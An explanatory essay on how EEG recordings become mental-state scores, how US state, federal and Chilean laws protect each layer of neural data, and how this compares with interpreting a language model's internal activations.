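# Raw neural signals, processed data and mental inferences: what neural-data laws protect and what the equivalent would be in an AI system

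## How a measurement becomes a claim about a mind

Neural data is the legal name for information that comes from measuring a person's brain or nerves. California, Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont protect it to some extent, according to LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), though their definitions differ. Legislators in other states are considering bills. Devices that produce such data are now used outside hospitals. White (2026), in *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift*, describes wireless headphones that report the wearer's focus and fatigue. They have 12 sensors for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

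Turning a voltage on the skin into a focus score takes several stages of processing. A law may apply at any of these stages, protecting the recording, the numbers that software computes from it, or the conclusion about the person's state of mind. Researchers who study the insides of AI language models go through comparable stages, starting with numbers inside the model and ending with a sentence about what those numbers stand for. This raises the question of which stage would matter to an AI system, if it could have a stake in its own privacy.

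### Five steps

1. Activity: what the nervous system does, whether or not anyone measures it.
2. Raw recording: the stored output of a sensor, before analysis.
3. Processed signal: numbers that software computes from the recording and that carry no mental label yet.
4. Mental-state inference: a score, label or sentence that someone presents as saying what a person thinks, feels, intends or attends to.
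5. Use: what somebody then does about it.

The fourth step differs in kind from the others. *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (Ienca, Fins and colleagues, 2021) defines brain data as "quantitative data about human brain structure, activity and function". That definition fits the second step well and the third tolerably, but it does not fit a statement that someone is bored. The paper uses the term "reverse inference" for the move from a pattern of brain activation to the mental process supposedly behind it. It also points out that people can draw conclusions about mental states from nonneural information, such as voice recordings or smartphone use, so they can reach the fourth step without taking the first three.

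### One attention score, from voltage to decision

Emotiv, a San Francisco company, documents its products in enough detail for an outsider to trace most of the steps that produce a score. Its headset has 14 sensors, which rest on the scalp on felt pads wet with saline. Each sensor picks up mainly the summed activity of large groups of neurons near the brain's surface, so the device does not detect most brain activity. Ienca and colleagues note that brain signals are mostly beyond conscious control, and that a person cannot hold one back as they can a remark.

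The electronics then reduce and filter the signal. According to Emotiv's *Technical specifications*, the headset samples internally at 2,048 Hz but delivers only 128 or 256 values a second from each sensor, in steps of 0.51 microvolts. At the lower rate, that makes 1,792 voltages a second. The headset keeps frequencies between 0.2 and 45 Hz, with further filters at 50 and 60 Hz, where mains electricity interferes. The values vary around an arbitrary offset of about 4,100 microvolts. Emotiv leaves this offset in the file and, in *Understanding Sensor Values in Exported CSV Data*, asks users to filter it out. A few values may be estimates, because the software can fill the gap when a sample does not arrive from the headset. It flags these estimates in a separate column, according to Emotiv's *Data sample object*. Even "raw" data therefore reflects hardware engineers' decisions about what to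 keep, but they have made no decision about minds, and nobody could judge a person's attention by looking at such a file.

Next comes the processed signal. In a support page, Emotiv's *Looking for help?*, the company gives the code. The software filters out slow drift, takes the last two seconds from each sensor (256 samples, at 128 a second) and subtracts their mean. It multiplies the samples by a curve that fades towards zero at both ends, so that the abrupt edges of the window do not show up as false frequencies. A Fourier transform then rewrites the 256 voltages as a sum of waves, with a complex number X for each frequency in steps of half a hertz. The power in a band is the average squared size of those numbers. For the alpha band, 8 to 12 Hz, the sum runs from the 16th to the 24th:

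P(alpha) = (|X₁₆|² + |X₁₇|² + … + |X₂₄|²) / 9

The software then applies a constant to correct for the length of the window. It repeats the sum for theta (4–8 Hz), low beta (12–16 Hz), high beta (16–25 Hz) and gamma (25–45 Hz). Then it moves the window forward by 16 samples (an eighth of a second) and repeats the calculations.

The processing thus reduces each window's 3,584 voltages to 70 powers, five for each sensor. An analyst can easily see from the powers, but not from the voltages, whether alpha is rising or falling. However, the squaring discards each wave's phase (where it was in its cycle), and the averaging removes the differences between frequencies within a band. Nobody can recover the voltages from the powers, so anyone who keeps only the powers has to use the bands the software engineers chose. Powers are also not always comparable between manufacturers. NeuroSky, another maker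 of EEG devices, warns in *EEG Band Power values* that its powers have no conventional unit and that comparing them with another system's may be meaningless.

A word about the mind first appears at the fourth step. Emotiv's *Performance Metrics* defines attention as "a measure of fixed attention to one specific task", and treats frequent switching between tasks as a sign of distraction. The software scores attention from 0 to 100 and gives one score every ten seconds, during which the sensors deliver 17,920 voltages. Emotiv does not publish the algorithm, so outsiders cannot check which parts of the signal determine the score. A similarly titled Emotiv page, *Performance metrics*, describes how the company built its measures through in-house experiments that aimed to put participants into a given state, such as attention. Researchers confirmed the state "where possible" by watching the participants,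 taking other bodily measurements and surveying them.

Those experiments make people pay attention and then record the EEG. The product infers attention from the EEG, which is a weaker inference because it also depends on how often the wearer is attentive. In an example with invented figures, a certain pattern appears in 80% of attentive moments and 30% of inattentive ones. If the wearer is attentive half the time, the probability that they are attentive when the pattern appears is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 73%. If they are attentive only a fifth of the time, the same pattern gives a probability of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40%. The two results differ only because of the assumption about how often the wearer is attentive, which a single number on a screen does not show.

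Scaling adds more assumptions. Emotiv's *CSV files* explains that the algorithm first produces an unscaled value, usually a single-digit number above or below zero, and that two people's ranges may not overlap. (The exported file labels this value "Raw", although it is already an inference about the wearer's mind and not the raw recording.) The software puts these values on a common scale by setting a minimum and a maximum, which it bases on population data at first and then adjusts during the session to fit the session's mean and variance.

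This puzzled at least one customer. Cui Hong, in *Interpretation of performance metrics*, a thread on Emotiv's user forum, had expected the scaled and unscaled scores to correlate at above 0.9 and found 0.7, with places where one rose while the other fell. Another participant, who wrote as if on the company's behalf, blamed the moving scale and gave a formula for rescaling a finished recording:

scaled = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (unscaled − middle) / range))

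Here the middle is halfway between the minimum and maximum, and the range is the distance between them. An unscaled value of 1 becomes 0.70 when the minimum is −3 and the maximum is 3, but 0.22 if the wearer's later output shifts those limits to 0 and 4. The limits are invented, but the arithmetic is the forum's. A manager who saw 70 before lunch and 22 after it might conclude that the employee had stopped concentrating, even though the model's output was the same both times. Comparing two employees is even riskier, since each score is relative to the wearer's own session.

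In the last step, whoever receives the score decides how to act on it. LAist reports that Dell, in an experiment with Emotiv's technology, used brain data to personalise employees' break schedules. *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health* (2024), a case study for the European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, gives a fuller account of a decision rule for a different product, a headband that measures fatigue in miners and truck drivers. The headband grades alertness from 1 to 5. If a driver stays at level 4 for two minutes, the device sends an alarm to the employer, whose policy may be to have the driver pull over. The employer decides at what point to intervene, and because the truck either stops or carries on, the outcome no longer reflects any uncertainty in the score.

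### The parallel in a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a new list, called an activation, for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. The model uses the last layer's numbers to calculate how probable each possible next token is. In a model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers in each list, a page of 500 tokens produces 30,000 activations, or 240 million numbers.

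A model's activations are about as legible as the voltages from a neural headset. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody decided in advance what any of the numbers would stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards. They look for features, which are directions or single units in the activations that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Some early studies did this by hand and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Newer tools include sparse autoencoders, which extract features in bulk, and natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation directly into text. These methods all produce an interpretation in ordinary language, either a label or a sentence, which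 a developer can use to monitor the model or alter its behaviour.

In an AI system, saved activations roughly correspond to the headset's recording, features to its band powers, and readable interpretations to its attention score. The weak point is also in a similar place. A researcher who can predict a sentence's length from an activation has shown that the activation contains that information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

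None of this implies that a language model has a mind or a privacy interest. A privacy interest is a stake in others not obtaining, holding or using information about oneself, and it must be strong enough to give them a moral reason not to. Only a being with moral status, one whose interests count for its own sake, can have such a stake, and philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any current AI system qualifies. Moral status might not be enough, since a creature could have an interest in avoiding pain but none in privacy. The question about AI is therefore which layer a privacy interest would attach to if a system had one, and we can study it without settling whether any system does.

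### Why the layer matters

A law that protected only recordings would not cover the fatigue level that the fatigue headband reports to employers. According to EU-OSHA, the display in the cab sends only the band's serial number and a fatigue level to the cloud, and the employer matches serial numbers to names separately. The case study counts this as a privacy safeguard, and it does protect workers against an outside hacker. But the workers' own fear, known in the industry as "get tired and get fired", is about the employer, who receives the fatigue level and can link it to a name.

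A law that covered only inferences would have the opposite gap. A company could store years of voltages and wait to draw conclusions from them. Ienca and colleagues expect that more will become inferable from stored brain data as decoding improves, which is one reason they want the law to treat brain data as a special category and protect it before anyone analyses it. Contracts can leave a similar gap. Emotiv has said that its clients agree not to use brain data to reward, punish or fire employees, according to Privacy International's *Emotiv claims brain monitoring will make workplace more efficient*. Such a promise restricts the fifth step but leaves the employer free to collect, process and infer. Rules for AI systems would face the same difficulty, because a ban on keeping activations would not cover a description already written from them.

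Employers can also draw conclusions about a worker's mind without measuring the nervous system. Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises legislators on mental privacy, told CalMatters, in an article republished by LAist, that neural data does not yet reveal as much about workers as their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate. If that is right, a rule that applies only to brain sensors misses the more informative sources for now. California has tried to cover both. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883, on workplace surveillance, on 30 September 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg summarises the bill as prohibiting employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data. It therefore restricts both a type of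 conclusion and a type of source data. Before the signing, LAist described an exception for brain data that employers use for safety, which may allow the fatigue headband but not an attention score that schedules breaks.

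## What neural-data laws cover at each layer

American states have mostly protected neural data by adding it to the list of sensitive data in an existing privacy law. Companies that handle it then have extra duties, such as asking for consent first. The law's definition of neural data, often a single sentence, determines whether those duties cover only the voltages a headset records or also the attention score computed from them.

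Six states have now enacted neural-data laws. Colorado's took effect in August 2024, California's in January 2025, Montana's in October 2025 and most of Connecticut's in July 2026 (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*). Delaware's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Vermont's on 1 January 2028.

### The definitions

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), the first of these laws, defines neural data as information "generated by the measurement of" activity in a person's central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or peripheral nervous system (the nerves that link the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body). The definition only includes information that "can be processed by or with the assistance of a device".

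California's Senate Bill 1223 covers the same two systems, but information from measuring the nervous system counts as neural data only if it is "not inferred from nonneural information". Mahoney (2024) gives this wording in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo to the board of the state's privacy regulator.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 1295 and Vermont's S.71 have no such exclusion. They cover "any information" that comes from measuring the central nervous system, but not the peripheral nervous system. *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, therefore calls Vermont's definition narrow compared with those of most other states. Data from a wristband that reads electrical signals in the arm is more likely to be protected in Colorado than in Connecticut or Vermont.

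Montana's Senate Bill 163, which amended a genetic privacy law, uses the term "neurotechnology data". Under the Montana Code Annotated's *30-23-102. Definitions* (2025), information qualifies if neurotechnology captures it, if someone generates it by measuring the nervous system, or if it is "data associated with neural activity". The definition excludes nonneural information, which in the code means information about what neural activity goes on to cause in the body, for example movement, a change in breathing rate or wider pupils.

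Delaware's House Bill 380 adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data. It also classifies some inferences as sensitive data in their own right, which none of the other five laws does for neural data.

The table shows whether each layer counts as protected neural data (or, in Delaware, as a protected inference), assuming the law applies to the company that holds it. It omits conditions about the company's purpose.

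| Law | Raw recording | Processed signal | Inference from neural data | Inference from nonneural information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded |
| California SB 1223 | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Excluded |
| Montana SB 163 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Connecticut SB 1295 | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Excluded |
| Vermont S.71 | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Excluded |
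| Delaware HB 380 | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Excluded, unless it reveals a sensitive category |

### Whether "generated by measuring" reaches a score

Raw recordings clearly fall within the definition of neural data, since a file of EEG voltages is what measuring a brain produces. Processing alone shouldn't exclude a signal, because a headset's electronics filter and downsample even these voltages before anyone can export them. If any computation after the sensor took information outside the definition, the exported file would fall outside it too, and the law would protect almost nothing.

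Some processed data must therefore still count as measurement. Alpha power describes the brain's electrical activity even though software has to calculate it, just as average speed is a measurement even though someone has to divide distance by time. This is a good reason to treat alpha power and other band powers as covered by the laws in California, Connecticut and Vermont. Montana's law covers them more clearly because it includes "data associated with neural activity."

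Colorado's act is harder to interpret because it contains a second, broader definition. "Biological data" comes from the "technological processing, measurement, or analysis" of a person's bodily or neural properties, whereas neural data comes from measurement alone. A headset company could argue that legislators deliberately left processing and analysis out of the definition of neural data. It could also argue that information that "can be processed" seems to mean information that has not been processed yet, but this argument is weak because band powers can be processed further, as when software turns them into an attention score.

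An attention score is further from the sensor. The argument for including it is that it cannot be produced without measuring the brain, and that Connecticut and Vermont use the very broad phrase "any information". The argument against is that the measurement itself only describes the brain. To infer attention from that description, the company adds a model trained on other people and assumptions about how often the wearer is attentive, and the score depends as much on these as on the electrodes.

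The wording of Vermont's statute is further evidence that a mental-state inference is more likely to fall outside the state's definition of neural data than inside it. The Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026), the enacted form of S.71, defines genetic data to include both "uninterpreted data" and "any information extrapolated, derived, or inferred therefrom". Its list of sensitive data also covers genetic or biometric data "or information derived therefrom", but lists neural data without that phrase. Courts often treat such a difference within one statute as deliberate.

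Colorado's legislative findings offer an argument for reading the law to cover inferences as well as raw data. Legislators found that neural data is extremely sensitive because it can reveal, among other things, "mental states, emotions, and cognitive functioning". It would be odd to protect a recording because it reveals someone's emotions but leave the revealed emotions unprotected. Such findings do not override a definition, but a court may consult them when the definition is ambiguous. Law360's *Key Issues Raised by Colorado's Brain Data Privacy Bill* (2024) concludes that the wording may cover only raw data. It contrasts Colorado's definition with one from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which explicitly includes both "first order data" from the nervous system and "second order inferences" based directly on it.

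Montana is the only state whose law appears to cover an attention score that software computes from EEG. Such a score is "associated with neural activity" on any ordinary reading, and the code's definition of neurotechnology includes devices that interpret the nervous system's responses as well as devices that record them.

Even if a score falls outside the definition of neural data, a company needs the wearer's consent to compute it, because Vermont's act requires consent to process neural data and defines processing to include analysis. The company may also process the recording only as far as is reasonably necessary for the purposes for which it collected the data. The definition matters more once the company wants to sell the score, because selling neural data requires the consumer's consent, but for ordinary personal data a consumer has to opt out of the sale, according to the Future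 of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. If attention scores fall outside the definition, a company that had lawfully produced a year of them could sell them to an advertiser unless the wearer opted out. It would need consent to sell the raw voltages, even though the advertiser could not read them.

### California's exclusion and what it implies

California's definition excludes inferences from nonneural information but does not mention inferences from neural information. One could argue that it therefore covers the latter. If "generated by measuring" already ruled out every inference, the explicit exclusion would be redundant, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make a clause redundant.

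The bill's history makes this less certain. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Consumer privacy* (2024) shows that the March 2024 version had no exclusion. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to its breadth and wanted it to cover only technologies that directly measure brain activity, arguing that data about the peripheral nervous system cannot reveal anyone's inner thoughts. Legislators kept peripheral nervous system data in the bill but added the exclusion. Mahoney quotes the reason from an Assembly committee's analysis: "all human behavior is ultimately the result of nervous system activity". Without some limit, a log of someone's keystrokes might have counted as neural data.

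The same analysis also described neural information as itself "inferred from the effects neurons have on their immediate surroundings", such as electrical activity. In that usage, an EEG voltage is already an inference about what neurons are doing. The exclusion would then apply to neural activity inferred from pupils or breathing, and would not affect attention scores. So the clause makes it somewhat more likely that California protects an inference from EEG, but it far from settles the matter.

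*Minding Your Data* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the category that California added as "personal information that reveals neural data". Whether this category covers an attention score depends on whether the score itself meets the definition of neural data. If it does, the score reveals itself and is covered. If it doesn't, the score can hardly reveal neural data, because nobody can work back from a score of 62 to the voltages behind it.

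The definition of neural data plainly excludes inferences from nonneural information, such as an app's inference from a person's messages that they are anxious. California still protects that inference under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The act's general definition of personal information covers inferences that a business draws from other personal information to build a profile of someone, including their psychological trends, attitudes and aptitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers' right to see the information a business holds about them extends to inferences the business has generated itself.

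A Californian can therefore ask to see the anxiety score, correct it and stop the company from selling it, whatever data it came from. The right to deletion probably does not apply, because it covers only information that a business has collected from the consumer, and the company produced this score itself. The person also cannot limit the score's use to what an average consumer would expect the service to need, because that right applies only to sensitive information. There may also be a small gap for a device that shows a stress reading and immediately discards it, because the general definition concerns inferences that go into a profile.

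The laws in Connecticut, Vermont and Colorado do not expressly exclude nonneural information, but they hardly need to exclude text, since reading a message does not measure a nervous system. Whether Colorado's law covers pulse and pupil size is less clear, because peripheral nerves control both. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), written for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that some definitions could technically include smartwatch data.

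Montana's exclusion has a different flaw. It covers nonneural information but, unlike California's, does not cover what someone infers from that information. Breathing rate is excluded, for example, but a conclusion from it that someone is frightened is not information about a physical effect, so the exclusion does not literally apply. To be protected, the conclusion would still have to qualify as "data associated with neural activity". A company would argue that it doesn't, because the code explains neural activity as the activity of neurons and glial cells (the nervous system's supporting cells), which its software never examined. The company would probably win, but the drafting leaves room for argument.

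### Conditions that switch protection on or off

In two states the company's purpose matters as well as the type of data.

California gives sensitive information extra protection only when a business collects or processes it "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer" (quoted in Victory). Whether a recording is protected therefore depends on a later step, the inference. A headband company that records voltages to score attention seems to meet this condition. A company whose implant lets a paralysed person move a cursor by brain activity, a use Mahoney mentions, may hold far more detailed recordings. But it can argue that the right to limit use does not apply, because it infers only an intended movement and not a characteristic of the person. If it later searched its stored recordings for signs of impulsiveness, the protection would begin then.

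The word "characteristics" may also be a problem for the headband company's customers, because it fits a lasting trait better than ten seconds of distraction. A regulator could answer that a few hundred distraction scores together describe how easily someone gets distracted, which is a characteristic.

Colorado's identification condition could remove almost all of the first row of the table. The state's operative list of sensitive data names biological data, which "includes neural data". The act defines biological data as data that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes", and companies rarely use EEG to identify people. If the condition applies to neural data as well, the law would not cover data from an attention headset at any layer, including the raw recording. Victory reads the act this way and doubts that it covers many consumer uses, if any.

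There is a reasonable argument against that reading. The act's definition of neural data has no identification condition. Stronger evidence comes from the opening declaration, where legislators say they need to expand sensitive data to include "biological data" and "neural data", as two separate items. Their findings also spend considerable space on mental states and emotions, which have nothing to do with identification. But the list is the operative law, and the declaration only explains it. The summary of the bill as introduced contains no identification condition, so legislators seem to have added it later, presumably to narrow the act's scope. The findings do claim that every brain is unique and that neural data may therefore link back to an individual. That does little to show that neural data meets the condition, which depends on how a company uses or intends to use the data, not on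 what someone could do with it.

If the condition does apply, protection depends on how a company uses the data. Biological data includes the results of processing and analysis, so if a company turned EEG into a "brainprint" for logging in, the law would protect the processed signal and perhaps any conclusions the company drew for that purpose. If the company turned the same EEG into a mood score instead, the law would not protect even the raw voltages.

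Colorado has a separate rule for inferences. Spivack and Victory note that the state's privacy regulations require companies to get consent to process "sensitive data inferences", with some exceptions for people over 13. The regulations define these as inferences that indicate matters such as race, religion, sexual orientation, citizenship or a health condition. An inference of depression would qualify, whether it came from EEG or shopping habits, but an inference of boredom would not.

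Some limits depend on who holds the data or whom it is about. Law360 notes that Colorado's privacy act does not apply to data about employees or job applicants. Vermont's definition of a consumer also excludes people acting as employees. These laws do not protect a truck driver in either state who is issued a fatigue headband by an employer, but at least in Vermont, the same driver could rely on the law after buying a meditation headset for home use. California's privacy act does protect employees.

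Most of the duties in Montana's law fall on an "entity", which the code still defines as an organisation that sells genetic tests to consumers or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. Victory suggests that legislators may have carried this definition over from the older genetic law by accident. As a result, a company that makes headsets and never touches DNA appears to have no duties under the law, even though Montana has the broadest definition of neural data. The rules for government are wider. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025) requires officials to have a warrant, an investigative subpoena or a waiver by the consumer before they can obtain search results from a consumer neurotechnology database.

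### Delaware's clause on inferences

On 2 September 2026, Governor Matt Meyer signed House Bill 380, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). According to the state's announcement, Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), the most consequential change is that the law treats inferences from other data as sensitive when companies use them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. Neural data is now one of those categories. This change probably does not provide the missing protection for mental-state inferences, although it appears to.

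Suppose an app reads someone's messages and gives them a mood score of 20 out of 100. If the score is accurate, it reveals that the person is unhappy, but unhappiness is not on the list. The list does include neural data, but the score reveals nothing about the person's alpha power or any other measurement of their brain. The other states define neural data as information from a measurement, and the app took no such measurement, so the score doesn't reveal neural data even if every mood is a state of the brain.

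The difficulty is that neural data has been added to a list of facts about a person, such as religion, national origin and health. An inference clause works well for these facts because they can be inferred from other evidence, but it works badly for neural data, which is itself a type of evidence. Read literally, the clause would protect an estimate of someone's brain activity that software made from their typing, which few people would care about, but not a guess from the same typing that they were miserable.

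Coverage is less certain if the mood score comes from a headset. McDermott Will & Schulte's summary, *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026), describes the clause as covering inferences that "relate to" a listed category, which would include a mood score that software computes from EEG. Under the narrower wording that the state quotes, the company would have to treat the score as sensitive only if it were itself neural data, because the score does not reveal neural data. The processed signal is more clearly covered, because band powers describe brain activity and so either are neural data or reveal it.

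Mental inferences can also be protected as health data. Delaware treats data about mental health conditions and treatment as sensitive, so an inference that someone is probably depressed qualifies whether it came from a headset or a diary. The clause probably covers a number that a company presents as "depression risk" but probably not the same number presented as "mood", so the label can matter more than the calculation. Vermont's act has a similar test for consumer health data, which is any personal data that a company uses to identify someone's mental or physical health condition, diagnosis or status.

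Two other parts of Delaware's law do cover an ordinary mood or attention score. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* says consumers' right of access now includes inferences about them. It also describes new rules for a "report", which is any communication of personal data that a company discloses to a third party for use in certain important decisions, including those about employment opportunities. A recommendation or summary can count as a report. Unlike most of the act, these rules protect employees.

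If an employer rejected a driver for a job based on fatigue scores sent by a headset company, the driver would be entitled to notice of the decision and a description of the data behind it. The driver could also ask for a human review, where technically feasible. The rule restricts the use of the score whether or not the score counts as neural data. It may not apply if the headset company only processes data on the employer's behalf, because the employer would then not be a third party.

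### Bills with wider definitions

Legislators have tried wording that would clearly protect more of these inferences. In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress called the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act). It defines neural data by measurement, as the states do, but adds a category of "other related data". This category covers biometric, physiological or behavioural information that does not directly measure the nervous system but that someone could use to "infer, predict, or reveal cognitive, emotional, or psychological states". Examples include heart rate variability, eye tracking and voice analysis.

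The category is wide, but it mainly covers the data that inferences are drawn from. Eye-tracking data would qualify because someone could infer boredom from it, even if nobody ever did. It is less clear whether the conclusion "bored" would also qualify. That conclusion is not obviously biometric or behavioural information, although one of the bill's examples, facial expression recognition, is already a form of interpretation. The bill would put no direct duties on companies. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to study both kinds of data and recommend a framework, and it would then restrict how federal agencies use neurotechnology.

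Illinois's House Bill 5179 defines neural data broadly, as information that "concerns the activity of" the nervous system and that someone can monitor, record or analyse. Information can concern brain activity without coming from a measurement of it, so a written conclusion about what a person's brain was doing would qualify, and an attention score might too. Colorado's bill also used "concerns" at first, according to the summary of its introduced version, but the final act replaced it with "generated by the measurement of". This is another small piece of evidence that Colorado's definition doesn't cover inferences. An earlier Illinois bill, *HB2984* (2025), copied California's exclusion instead. It went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2025.

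The Vermont General Assembly's *H.366* (2025) used Colorado's definition, which includes the peripheral nervous system. Other Vermont proposals that year defined neural data to include inferred mental states. S.71, which Governor Phil Scott signed on 16 June 2026, did not keep that wording. Its definition has only the sentence about measuring the central nervous system and does not mention mental states.

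Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (February 2026) found no uniform definition of neural data in other states' 2026 bills either, although Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) reports that most of those bills base their definitions on measurements of nervous-system activity.

### Broad rights in Vermont and Chile

A legislature can also state a right in general terms without specifying which layers it covers. Vermont did this with Act 101 in May 2026, a month before S.71. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises each person's right to "mental and neural data privacy" and to protection from unauthorised access to their brain activity. Brain activity comes before any recording, so on paper this right begins a step earlier than the other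 laws do. It may also cover more inferences, if "mental" data means information about the mind from any source. The phrase could equally mean mental privacy plus the privacy of neural data, and the act doesn't define it. A state advisory council must propose definitions by 15 January 2027. Until then the rights have little practical effect because, as Cooley points out, the act contains no duties for businesses and no penalties.

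Chile put similar language in its constitution, where a court could enforce it. Law 21.383, of October 2021, amended the article on the right to life and to physical and psychological integrity. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to serve people. It also requires legislators to regulate the use of technology on people and to protect especially "brain activity, as well as the information coming from it" (in translation). "Coming from" is a looser connection than "generated by measuring". It clearly covers a recording and band powers, and fairly clearly covers a mood score derived from them. On a broad reading, it might even cover speech and behaviour, which also come from brain activity. California's legislators wrote their exclusion to avoid this problem.

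The first major test involved Emotiv's Insight headset. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought one and used it with a free licence. Emotiv recorded his brain data and stored it in its cloud, but he could not export his recordings without a paid licence. He brought a constitutional action, arguing that the company's handling of the data exposed him to risks such as hacking, re-identification and commercial reuse. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised the data it used for research. The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected his claim.

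The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. It did not accept that anonymising the data removed the need for specific consent to research, and held that the authorities should carefully review this kind of technology before companies sell it in Chile. It ordered the country's public health institute and customs service to examine the headset and how Emotiv handled its data. It also ordered Emotiv to delete all information in its cloud or portals that related to Girardi's use of the device. The deletion order did not distinguish between voltages, band powers and performance scores, so the court did not have to decide where to draw the line between brain information and conclusions about the mind. The order covered only Girardi's data, because in Chile a judgment binds only the parties to the case.

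## Whether law should protect the recording or the inference

Most neural-data laws are source-based, meaning they protect information because it came from measuring the nervous system. A source-neutral rule would protect conclusions about a person's mind, whatever data they came from. Some people support both kinds of protection. The ethicist Marcello Ienca was the lead author of the 2021 proposal to give brain data special legal status, and in 2024 he co-wrote a paper arguing that laws confined to neural data are too narrow. A person can consistently believe that brain recordings need protection and that much other data does too, but a legislature has to choose one definition or do the extra work of writing both.

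### The case for protecting the recording

The people behind the state laws deliberately chose to protect neural data at its source. In KFF Health News' *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices*, Sean Pauzauskie, the neurologist who proposed Colorado's law to its eventual sponsor, sees the Colorado, Montana and California laws as safeguards for the data as such, and not as rules for the algorithms that companies might run on it. The article also quotes Daniel Zolnikov, the Republican senator who sponsored Montana's law, as wanting "a very hard line in the sand". He wanted people to own their data completely, companies to need their consent, and anyone to be able to have their data deleted.

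A recording is easier to define in law than an inference. It is a file with a known origin, so a company can find and delete it. A regulator can check whether a product has electrodes without first deciding what counts as attention. In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) argues for a rule that applies regardless of the data's source, but grants that a boundary at the neural source has "genuine administrative clarity".

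Recording can also be an intrusion in itself. An implant requires surgery, and the patient cannot take it off. Some devices stimulate the brain as well as recording from it, so whoever controls the device may be able to influence the person. Ienca and colleagues add that brain information includes inner speech and actions a person considered but never carried out. Until now, people could keep these private even from someone who watched everything they did.

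Brain recordings also tend to contain more than their purpose requires. The law firm Lewis Silkin says in *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026) that most neurotechnology devices are always on, which makes it hard to collect only the data a stated purpose needs. Someone who agrees to a focus score therefore also hands over whatever else is in the signal. Magee, Ienca and Farahany want much broader laws in *Beyond neural data* (2024), but they accept this point. They suggest that companies could sometimes protect people by collecting only the inferences, because the raw data is correlated with sensitive facts unrelated to the product.

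Cathy Kipp, the Democratic legislator who sponsored Colorado's bill, makes the strongest argument against a law that protects only inferences. If a company collects the data today, she asked, "what can you read from it five years from now"? On this view, the law has to protect the recording before anyone knows which inferences it will support, because the data may have changed hands several times by the time someone draws a damaging one.

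### What later software could read from old recordings

Kipp's argument assumes that recordings contain information that current software cannot extract but future software will. Experiments so far make this much more plausible for some kinds of information than for others.

Decoding is easier when researchers know what the person was perceiving. In a study mentioned by KFF Health News, neuroscientists reconstructed a Pink Floyd song from the brain signals of 29 epilepsy patients, who had listened to it with electrodes implanted in their brains. The researchers could compare their reconstruction with the original song, but a private thought has no original to compare with.

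Imagined pictures are an intermediate case, because an experimenter can at least ask someone to imagine a particular picture. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct such pictures from brain activity. In almost all the methods, a decoder turns the brain's response into numbers that represent the picture's content, and a generator draws a picture from those numbers. For all the imagery reconstructions with published scores, researchers fitted the system to brain activity from people looking at pictures, then applied it to activity from people imagining them.

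Decoders are less accurate when people imagine a picture than when they see one. Zhang and colleagues compared published results for five decoders on tests in which human judges chose which image a reconstruction matched. Scores were between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones, and the ranking of the decoders changed. Because the results came from separate publications, they treat the drop as a warning sign rather than a controlled measurement.

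These tests were also far easier than reading a stranger's thoughts. In every reconstruction that researchers scored against an image, participants were recalling a specific picture they had seen before. All of them came from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain and requires a large scanner. EEG carries some information about imagined content, most reliably in alpha activity towards the back of the head, but the review found no EEG reconstruction of an imagined picture that had been scored against a target image. A stored EEG file from an attention headset may therefore reveal more one day than it does now, but nobody has come close to reconstructing a picture from one.

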